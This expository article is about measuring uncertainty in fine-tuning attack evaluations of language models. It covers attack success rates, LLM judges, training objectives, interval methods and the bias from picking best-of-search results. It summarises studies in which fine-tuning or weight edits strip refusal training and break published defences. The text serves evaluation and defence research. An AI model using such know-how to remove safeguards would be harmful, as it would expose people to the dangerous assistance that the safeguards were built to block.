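# Reporting uncertainty in fine-tuning attack evaluations across data budgets

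## What fine-tuning attack experiments measure

Fine-tuning means further training a language model already trained on a very large body of text. A developer supplies a smaller dataset of prompts and desired responses, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable. A travel company might fine-tune a general model on its booking messages, or a clinic on patient consultations. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

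Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards the kinds of responses people prefer when comparing them. Later fine-tuning can undo part of this refusal training. In a fine-tuning attack experiment, researchers measure this effect by fine-tuning a model that refuses harmful requests and then sending it such requests. The share it fulfils is the attack success rate (ASR).

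### Harmful and harmless training data

The word "attack" also covers cases in which nobody intends harm. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious from accidental tampering. Someone who tampers maliciously trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers in order to remove its safeguards. Tampering is accidental when a developer adapts a model to an ordinary task, using data with no objectionable content, and the safeguards weaken as a side effect.

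Both effects have been known since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 1.8% to 91.8%. One pass through Alpaca, a harmless general instruction dataset, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting rates differ because the two tests used different system prompts.) More recent models show the same ordering. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, Hossain and colleagues report an average harmfulness score of 0.85 out of 1 after malicious fine-tuning and other attacks, and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. These scores lean towards the worst case because, for each attack, the researchers tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful one that left the model's general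 ability largely intact.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, by amounts that vary widely. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of ordinary data, for 16 combinations. Fifteen of the 16 resulting models refused harmful requests less often than before, and the drop ranged from zero to 64.5 percentage points. In a separate case, training on 8,000 patient–doctor consultations lowered a clinical assistant's refusal rate on one benchmark from 87.0% to 57.5%. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after training on 5,000 booking-support exchanges. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports up to a fourfold rise in compliance with unsafe prompts, depending on the language of the training data and of the test.

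Some results point the other way, or at least differ on the size of the effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall change in safety; seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts. These were finished models from several developers, so their training recipes varied along with the data. Seth and colleagues measured drops of at most 5.6 points with mathematics data, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes substantial damage from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, though less than from harmful data.

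The reason harmless data has this effect is only partly clear. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the questions in two harmless datasets. Its harmfulness rose far less than when it was trained on the human-written answers to the same questions. This suggests that the increase comes mostly from unfamiliar content in the data and that the mechanics of fine-tuning contribute little.

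### How researchers produce an attack success rate

To measure an ASR, researchers start with a list of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use. Fraser and colleagues used 440 from an existing benchmark, 10 for each of 44 categories. Researchers may send each request unchanged or put it inside jailbreak wording, a fixed text meant to make refusal less likely, for example by asking the model to play a role. The fine-tuned model responds, and a judge decides whether the response fulfils the request.

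The judge is usually another language model, because a large study produces too many responses for people to read. Qi and colleagues used a judge that scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the rate. The judge used by Fraser and colleagues made a yes-or-no decision. StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark with its own judge, grades each response between 0 and 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The ASR is the mean of these decisions or grades over all the requests.

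A graded score depends on both a model's willingness to comply and its ability to do so. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, two models of very different size refused about equally often after malicious tampering (12% and 10% of the time), but the smaller averaged 0.76 and the larger 0.84, mainly because the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. The clinical assistant that Seth and colleagues tested responded to one harmful request by repeating a stock sentence, which neither refused nor fulfilled the request, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not always give the attack success rate.

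### Six training objectives

The damage may depend on the training objective, the loss that fine-tuning minimises, as well as on the data. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each example response, token by token, given the prompt. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The loss contains nothing about safety.
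- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred one and a rejected one. It raises the probability of the preferred response against that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen reference model.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the supervised loss. The model learns to produce the preferred response and, in the same step, to favour it over the rejected one, without a reference model.
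- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control marker in front of each prompt, such as one that stands for safe behaviour. Researchers supply the marker again when they use the model.
- Inoculation prompting adds to some training prompts an explicit instruction to show an unwanted behaviour. The hypothesis is that the model then ties that behaviour to the instruction and does not show it unasked.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

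In that study, the rejected responses used for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones. Training with these two objectives therefore used information about safety that plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not, so a gap between them and SFT may be partly due to that information as well as to the form of the loss.

### The grid behind each result

Researchers usually repeat the measurement at several data budgets, meaning different amounts of fine-tuning data. They may count a budget in tokens, examples, training steps or epochs (complete passes through the dataset). One budget is seldom enough because the damage may not grow steadily. Fraser and colleagues saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five epochs and found that harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its new level, depending on the model and dataset. Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily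 raise the harmfulness rate further.

A reported ASR is thus an average over some part of a grid with six layers. Chance can enter at each of them.

| Layer | What it is | How chance can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The loss that fine-tuning minimises | Some objectives alter the data at random; inoculation prompting, for instance, changes a random share of the prompts |
| Data budget | The amount of fine-tuning data | A small budget holds only some of the available examples, and another selection could produce a different model |
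| Training run | One complete fine-tuning of a model | The random seed sets the order of the data and other random choices in training |
| Attack wording | The text around the request, if any | A handful of wordings stand in for the many that people could use |
| Prompt | One harmful request | A few hundred requests stand in for a much larger population |
| Sampled response | One answer to one prompt | A model normally draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed |

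A fine-tuning attack experiment can produce many scores from few independent trials. One might cover six objectives and six data budgets, with three training runs per objective and a checkpoint from each run at every budget. If each checkpoint gives one response to each of 200 prompts under each of five attack wordings, the judge has 108,000 responses to score, or 18,000 per objective. Those 18,000 scores come from only three training runs, so if one run turns out badly by chance, all 6,000 of its scores are affected.

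Fraser and colleagues measured the chance variation in two of these layers. First they ran the same benchmark five times on the same fine-tuned model, sampling new answers each time, and the results varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them. Then they fine-tuned five models identically except for the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs on a harmless dataset, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. These scores also include randomness from sampling, but some differences between seeds remained when the researchers removed that randomness by having the models always choose the most probable token.

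### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a fine-tuned model fulfils 20 of 200 harmful requests. Its measured ASR is 10%. Another 200 requests of the same kind might have given 17 successes, or 24, with nothing about the model changed. The standard error is the typical distance that chance alone puts between such an estimate and its target quantity, the true value that the estimate is meant to capture. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts of a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts, so the target quantity here is the model's rate over that whole population. For yes-or-no scores the formula is

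standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of prompts. With p = 0.10 and n = 200 this gives √(0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 10% ± 4.2 points, or 5.8% to 14.2%. The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the target quantity. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of prompts, so at the same rate, 800 prompts, four times as many, would halve both its width and the standard error, which would fall to 1.06 points.

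An interval covers only the chance variation included in its calculation. The one above accounts for which prompts were drawn and, because the model answered each prompt once, for the randomness of those answers. It applies to one checkpoint from one training run under one attack wording, and a different seed could have produced a model with a different true rate. At the harmfulness levels that Fraser and colleagues measured, an interval from their 440 prompts would extend about four points each way. It would describe one of their five models and would not show that a model trained with another seed might score nine points higher.

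The interval also doesn't account for errors by the judge, or for differences between the prompt list and the population of interest. Error from an unrepresentative list can be much larger than sampling error. Seth and colleagues tested one model, fine-tuned on medical data, on two standard lists of harmful requests. It refused 79.5% of the first and 22.1% of the second. Adding prompts to either list would narrow its interval but wouldn't remove the difference between the two rates.

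These cautions hardly mattered for the early findings, because noise could not plausibly turn 1.8% into 91.8% on 330 prompts. They matter more when comparing training objectives. When Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged ASR over attack wordings and data budgets, the highest and lowest of the six objectives differed by between 0.5 and 4.7 points, depending on the dataset, and the 95% intervals around the individual rates ranged from ±1.0 to ±1.9 points. On 200 prompts, a three-point gap is six responses. A developer who chooses an objective because of such a gap may lose task performance or need extra data without gaining any safety. Seth and colleagues had the same problem when comparing methods for repairing weakened models. Each of their figures came from a single run, and they declined to rank the leading methods by small differences.

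## Deciding which attack success rate is being compared

The fine-tuned model that fulfilled 20 of 200 harmful requests has a measured attack success rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of 5.8% to 14.2%. This interval estimates how often the model would fulfil requests from the population that the 200 represent. If the claim concerns only these 200 requests, and the model always chooses the most probable token, the rate needs no interval because repeating the test would give 10% again. If the claim concerns the training objective, these data are not enough to compute an interval because they come from a single training run.

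Researchers have to decide which attack success rate they are estimating before they calculate anything. The rate can describe the particular models they trained or the training method, and it can cover only the prompts on their list or a wider population of prompts. They also need to decide whether to score one response per prompt or the best of many, and whether the person fine-tuning the model is assumed to be an ordinary user or a determined attacker.

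### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). It must make sense to compare the quantities the rates are meant to measure, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part. An ASR comparison would fail the second if the judge made more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

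A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat reported ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31. The attack that scored 0.31 got one response per request. The attack that scored 0.89 got 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The higher figure is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

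Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the sampling experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all sampling settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as sampling became more random, because more requests had a small chance of success. In another test, they sent each of 160 unmodified requests to the smaller model 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

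Scoring the best of many responses can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always fulfils 12% of requests and never fulfils the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of fulfilling any request each time it responds. With one response per request, A scores 12% and B scores 10%, so A looks slightly less safe. With the best of 20 responses, A still scores 12%, but B scores 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%. Both rates are legitimate, because the single-response rate applies to someone who asks once and the best-of-20 rate applies to someone who asks up to 20 times and can recognise a harmful answer.

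The population of prompts needs the same care. The 160 requests came from a published list based on AI companies' usage policies, and Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten under "political activities" against OpenAI's policy. They judged that fulfilling one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. An interval computed from such a list would generalise to similarly doubtful requests. Rates for different categories of harm are also hard to compare because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A higher rate in one category may only mean that its requests were milder.

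### When fine-tuning is the attack

Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that use a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, since these need a different setup. Their two conditions still apply to these attacks, but the target quantity needs more parts because fine-tuning changes the model that answers every prompt, while a jailbreak changes only the prompt.

Let p be the probability that one response fulfils a given request. For a fine-tuned model, p depends on the request and on the objective, data budget, training settings and random seed used to produce the model. The appropriate summary of p depends on the question being asked.

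| Question | Target quantity |
|---|---|
| How often do the three models we trained fulfil our 200 requests? | Mean of p over those three models and 200 requests |
| How often does a model trained with this objective fulfil harmful requests? | Mean of p over all possible seeds and the whole population of requests, with the training settings fixed |
| How many requests succeed for a user who tries k times? | Mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the same seeds and requests |
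| How harmful a model can an attacker get by tuning the settings? | The highest mean of p that any permitted setting gives |
| How many requests succeed for an attacker who trains several models and tries each request on all of them? | Mean, over requests, of the chance that at least one of the models succeeds |

A statement such as "DPO is safer than SFT" belongs in the second row. It compares training objectives, so its sample is the few models trained with each objective, no matter how many prompts those models answered.

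The table also separates two kinds of repeated attempt. Sampling another response from the same model takes almost no compute compared with training another model. "Best of ten" could refer to three different quantities: ten responses from one model, ten models tried on every request, or the single best of ten models.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, show how much this can matter. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by either of two defences, SEAM and TAR. Their attack alters the weights without fine-tuning and has 96 possible settings. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, they scored it in several ways:

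| How the attack was scored | ASR with SEAM | ASR with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, picked at random | 4% | 5% |
| One setting, picked for its success on separate validation prompts | 58% | 6% |
| Success if any of the 96 settings works on that prompt | 73% | 26% |

SEAM and TAR look equally good with a random setting. With a well-chosen setting, the ASR under SEAM is almost ten times that under TAR, and with all 96 settings it is nearly three times as high. The attack and the protected models are the same in all three comparisons.

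Attack success rates can also differ in whether the model has already trained on the test requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that 75.3% of the test items in the original evaluation of a defence called RepNoise also appeared in the data used for the attack. A rate measured that way mostly reflects performance on familiar requests and is weak evidence about new ones.

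### An average user or the strongest attacker

Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security, which correspond roughly to accidental and malicious tampering. For average-case safety, the quantity to estimate is the mean attack success rate over the datasets, settings and seeds that ordinary users typically have, while for worst-case security it is the maximum over everything an adversary might try.

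No experiment can cover everything, so a worst-case claim has to come with limits. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) limits its claim in this way. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They measured capability, not ASR, but researchers can limit a worst-case ASR in the same terms. The strength of the attack is then part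 of the target quantity, and two defences are comparable only if they faced equally strong attacks.

Attack strength can depend on details that look too minor to report. Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR, whose developers had reported that they resisted fine-tuning. Merely repeating the original attacks with other random seeds sometimes broke both defences. Changes to the code and settings had further effects:

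- For RepNoise, the researchers kept the model, data and main settings and replaced the original training code with a widely used library. The attack then succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one. One fault in the original code was that it trained the model on padding, the filler that brings examples to equal length.
- For TAR, a small change to the training schedule turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that succeeded consistently.
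- The format of the test mattered as well. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25%, no better than guessing, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and took the answers from its full responses.

The original figures for the two defences were fair descriptions of the attacks their developers had run, since repeat runs with the original code gave results both above and below them. The mistake was to treat them as results for fine-tuning attacks in general. This mistake may be common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

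Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to make attack strength explicit. They tested 21 models against nine attacks. Their search of 40 trials per model covered eight of the attacks (the ninth was too expensive to search). An optimisation program used earlier results to propose each new set of settings. A trial could be chosen as the best only if the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than a tenth of its original value. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1.

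The limit on lost capability matters because a search for harmfulness alone can select a model that is no longer competent. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but would have been little use to anyone making them. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% also raised the harmfulness scores, so the definition of the target quantity must include the limit.

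A TamperBench score estimates how harmful an attacker can make a model in 40 trials with a fixed dataset while preserving most of the model's ability. The score does not correspond to a single data budget, because the search also chose the number of training steps. To draw a worst-case curve over data budgets, researchers would have to run a separate search at each budget.

### Why the best result of a search is too high

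Each trial's score in a search is its true rate plus some error. The highest score is usually above that trial's true rate, because picking the highest score favors trials whose error was positive.

Suppose an attacker's settings make no difference at all and every one of them gives a true ASR of 30%. Researchers test each setting on its own sample of 200 prompts, so each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points. The more settings they try, the higher the best measured rate will be on average:

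| Settings tried | Average of the highest measured ASR | Excess over the true 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 31.8% | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 33.8% | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 35.0% | 5.0 points |
| 40 | 37.0% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary interval does not account for choosing a result because it was high. A winner that scores 37% would have a 95% interval of 30.3% to 43.7%, which just misses the true rate.

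In real searches, the bias can be larger or smaller than in this example. Researchers usually test every trial on the same prompts, which lowers the bias because an easy list raises all the scores together without affecting which trial scores highest. Each trial is also a separate training run, and random variation between seeds raises the bias. The bias is smaller if some settings really are much better than others, because fewer of them have a realistic chance of scoring highest.

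The remedy is to use the search only to choose a setting, then measure that setting again by training new models with fresh seeds and testing them on prompts not used in the search. Both the seeds and the prompts need to be new, because old seeds would carry over the luck of the original training run and old prompts would inflate the score of a setting that happened to do well on them. In the example, the retest would average 30%. More generally, the search score on average overestimates the best setting's rate. The retest gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's rate, but it tends to underestimate the best setting's rate because the chosen setting may not be the best one.

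Sometimes random variation between training runs is part of the threat, because an attacker can train five models and keep the most harmful one. To estimate that model's attack success rate, researchers should retest the saved model on new prompts rather than retrain it. Its original score may be high partly by chance, and a chance high score doesn't help the attacker. To estimate how well this attack works on average, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure, training five models and choosing the best each time.

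Wallace and colleagues kept selection and testing separate in their cybersecurity experiments. They trained on one group of hacking challenges, used another to decide when to stop training, and held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. Hossain and colleagues report the maximum scores found in the search itself. A bias of a few points would hardly affect their main conclusion, that every model is vulnerable, but it matters more when comparing models with similar scores. Their undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all have worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Each of these scores is the maximum over nine attacks, and for eight of those attacks the result is already the best of up to 40 trials.

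For the same reason, trying more settings for one training objective than for another can create a difference between them. If researchers try 40 settings for one objective and five for the other, the table gives an expected gap of 3.2 points even when both have the same true rate. Vennemeyer and colleagues found gaps of 0.5 to 4.7 points between the best and worst of six objectives. Searching for the safest setting biases the result downward instead, because the lowest of many measured rates is too low. A new defence that its developers tuned carefully will then look safer than a baseline they ran once.

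### Shared settings or separate tuning

Researchers who compare objectives can use the same learning rate and other training settings for all of them, or tune the settings separately for each objective.

A learning rate that suits SFT may be too low for DPO, so comparing them under shared settings may not be fair, even though only the loss differs. The DPO model would barely change and would keep most of its refusals, so a low ASR would reflect how little it had learned. Some settings also have no counterpart in other objectives, such as the penalty strength in KL-regularised fine-tuning, which SFT lacks. With a penalty near zero, the method is almost the same as SFT. If the reference is the original model, a very strong penalty leaves that model and its ASR almost unchanged. The method's ASR therefore depends on the penalty strength chosen.

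Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that the value of tuning depends on the model and the strength of the attack, although they tuned defences, not objectives. They tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, then searched again for the strongest attack on the tuned version. Under the weakened attack, tuned Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned scored below 0.82.

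The choice between separate tuning and shared settings should depend on the target quantity. For a claim about ordinary developers, separate tuning is closer to practice, and the criterion should be performance on the developer's own task, since that is what developers usually tune for. Researchers should give each objective the same number of trials, choose settings without looking at the ASR, and then measure the ASR on fresh training runs. For a claim about attackers, the criterion is harmfulness under a limit on lost capability, again with equal numbers of trials. Shared settings suit the narrower question of what effect the loss has when everything else stays the same. Even then, one shared setting is weak evidence, so it helps to repeat the comparison at several settings and report how well each model learned its task.

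Comparing objectives at equal data budgets also requires deciding whether to count examples or tokens. A DPO example contains two responses and an SFT example only one, so 1,000 examples of each do not contain the same number of tokens. An objective can look safer than another when the number of examples is equal but less safe when the number of tokens is equal, particularly where the ASR rises quickly with more data.

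## Putting an interval on one rate at one budget

In the simplest case, one fine-tuned model at one data budget answers each of 60 different harmful requests once. Suppose the judge counts 4 successes, and assume for now that it makes no mistakes. The measured ASR is 4/60, or 6.7%. The interval around it covers only this model, not others trained with different seeds.

### Intervals for a few successes

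The intervals so far have all been normal intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Here the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.4% to 13.0%. The formula assumes that measured rates from repeated studies would follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. That is roughly true when there are many successes and many failures, but with about four successes the distribution is lopsided.

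The formula also computes the standard error from the measured rate as if that were the true rate. A sample with unusually few successes therefore gives both a low estimate and a short interval. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible true rate separately. It includes a rate if the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that the possible rate would imply. A true rate of 15% would imply a standard error of 4.6 points. The measured 6.7% is 8.3 points away, or 1.8 standard errors, so the Wilson interval includes 15%, which the normal interval leaves out. A true rate of 1% would imply a standard error of only 1.3 points and put the measured rate 4.4 standard errors away, so the Wilson interval leaves out 1%, which the normal interval includes. The two limits are

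(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n the number of prompts and z = 1.96. For 4 successes in 60 they are 2.6% and 15.9%.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which four or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would. For s successes in n trials, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of a Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of a Beta(s + 1, n − s) distribution. Here the interval is 1.8% to 16.2%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

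The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A computer draws 60 scores at random from the 60 observed scores, putting each one back before drawing the next, and records the success rate. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded rates.

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible and updates it with the data. A common assumption is that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. The updated distribution is then Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%.

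| Method | 4 successes in 60 | 0 successes in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.4% to 13.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 1.7% to 13.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.6% to 15.9% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Exact | 1.8% to 16.2% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 2.7% to 15.9% | 0.04% to 5.9% |

With no successes, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and the bootstrap can only redraw failures, so both intervals shrink to a single point. This can easily happen in fine-tuning studies at small data budgets, where a model may still refuse nearly everything. For zero successes in n trials, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. Sixty refusals out of 60 are therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, and bringing the limit below 1% takes 368 refusals out of 368.

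### How often the intervals are right

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated data. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and the researchers recommend using one of those.

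Most of the simulated rates were far from zero, so 92.5% overstates the coverage for a model that refuses most requests. If the true ASR is 5% and the test has 60 prompts, the normal interval contains the true rate in only 81% of repetitions. Most of the misses come from samples with zero or one success, which make up 19% of all samples and give intervals that end below 5%. In the same case, the Wilson interval covers the true rate 97% of the time and the exact interval 99%.

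Miller recommends the normal formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but both recommendations assume many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works with thousands of questions, and they deliberately set no minimum because the number needed depends on the case. The number of successes is a better guide than the number of prompts. A common textbook rule asks for at least ten successes and ten failures. A result of 350 successes in 440 prompts meets this rule, but if the same test is broken down into 44 categories of ten prompts, none of the categories can meet it. The Wilson interval for one success in ten prompts runs from 2% to 40%.

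The Wilson interval is a sensible default for yes-or-no scores because it takes no extra effort and agrees closely with the normal interval in large samples. The exact interval suits claims where understating the risk would be worse than reporting too wide a range.

### Several wordings of one prompt

Vennemeyer and colleagues gave each model every harmful request in five jailbreak wordings. Suppose the 60 requests each appear in five wordings and 20 of the 300 responses succeed. The rate is again 6.7%, and the standard error would be 1.4 points if the responses were independent. They are not, because a borderline request may succeed in several wordings, while one that the model firmly refuses may fail in all five. The test still contains only 60 requests, however many wordings it uses.

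Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related scores, in this case the five for one request:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The first term is the square of the ordinary standard error. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores from the same cluster, and s̄ is the overall mean. A pair adds to the total when both scores lie on the same side of the mean, so the standard error rises if scores in a cluster tend to agree. It stays about the same if they are unrelated, because the pairs roughly cancel.

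When every cluster has m scores, the formula amounts to multiplying the squared standard error by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. The design effect rises from 1 at ρ = 0 to m at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, each request succeeds in all its wordings or in none, so 300 responses to 60 requests carry no more information than 60 responses.

Miller's results for real tests suggest realistic values of ρ. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, so it resembles a set of requests in several wordings. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies ρ ≈ 0.28. The ratios were 1.10 and 3.05 for two reading tests with several questions about each passage, so researchers should estimate ρ from their own data. With ρ = 0.28 and five wordings, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12. The standard error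 rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points, and the 300 responses are equivalent to about 300/2.12 ≈ 142 independent ones. The Wilson formula with n = 142 gives an approximate interval of 3.6% to 12.0%, compared with 4.4% to 10.1% if all 300 are treated as independent.

A simpler method, which gives almost the same standard error, is to average the five scores for each request and then apply the ordinary formula for the standard error of a mean to the 60 averages. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole requests, each with all its responses.

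Both methods treat the five wordings as fixed, so the interval applies to new requests put into those same wordings. It does not extend to other jailbreaks, for which five wordings would be a very small sample. Clustered standard errors also need a fair number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered normal intervals still contained the true value less often than they should in small datasets, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached nominal coverage at every dataset size.

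### Repeated responses and graded scores

Several responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. They remove some of the noise from random sampling but add no new prompts. If the model answers each of n prompts K times, the variance (the squared standard error) of the mean is

(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance of the true success probability between prompts and W is the average variance between responses to one prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two responses per prompt then cut the variance by a third and four by a half, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

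The gain is smaller when most prompts always get the same result. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with varying seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, five responses received the same label on about 76% of prompts. Across all 20 responses, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. On a list like this, adding prompts usually narrows the interval more than adding responses, though a few responses per prompt help with borderline requests.

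Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise because it changes the model's behaviour, and therefore the target quantity. Miller shows that it can also increase the variance. Suppose a model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. If the model always picks its likelier answer, every chance becomes 0 or 1, and B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Even a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most probable token, does not guarantee identical results. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label across five runs, partly because of small differences in the computer's arithmetic and partly because of the judge.

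For graded scores, the standard error of the mean comes from the general formula √(s²/n), where s² is the sample variance of the scores. Suppose 52 of 60 responses score 0 and the other eight score 0.5. The mean is 0.067, the same as for four full successes, but the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 3.2. The yes-or-no formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), overstates the standard error here because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than scores of only 0 and 1 with the same mean. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models made this error with fractional scores.

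The exact interval does not apply to graded scores, and when most scores are zero, a normal or bootstrap interval has the same weaknesses as before. One cautious option is to put the mean score into the Wilson formula, which usually gives an interval that is too wide. Another is to report the share of responses above a stated threshold alongside the mean.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. A real judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful responses it counts as successes, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses it wrongly counts as successes. If α is the true ASR, the expected measured rate is

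expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a difference between equally safe systems. In their example, both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge's TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second, they are 90% and 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the judge's error rates on the two systems.

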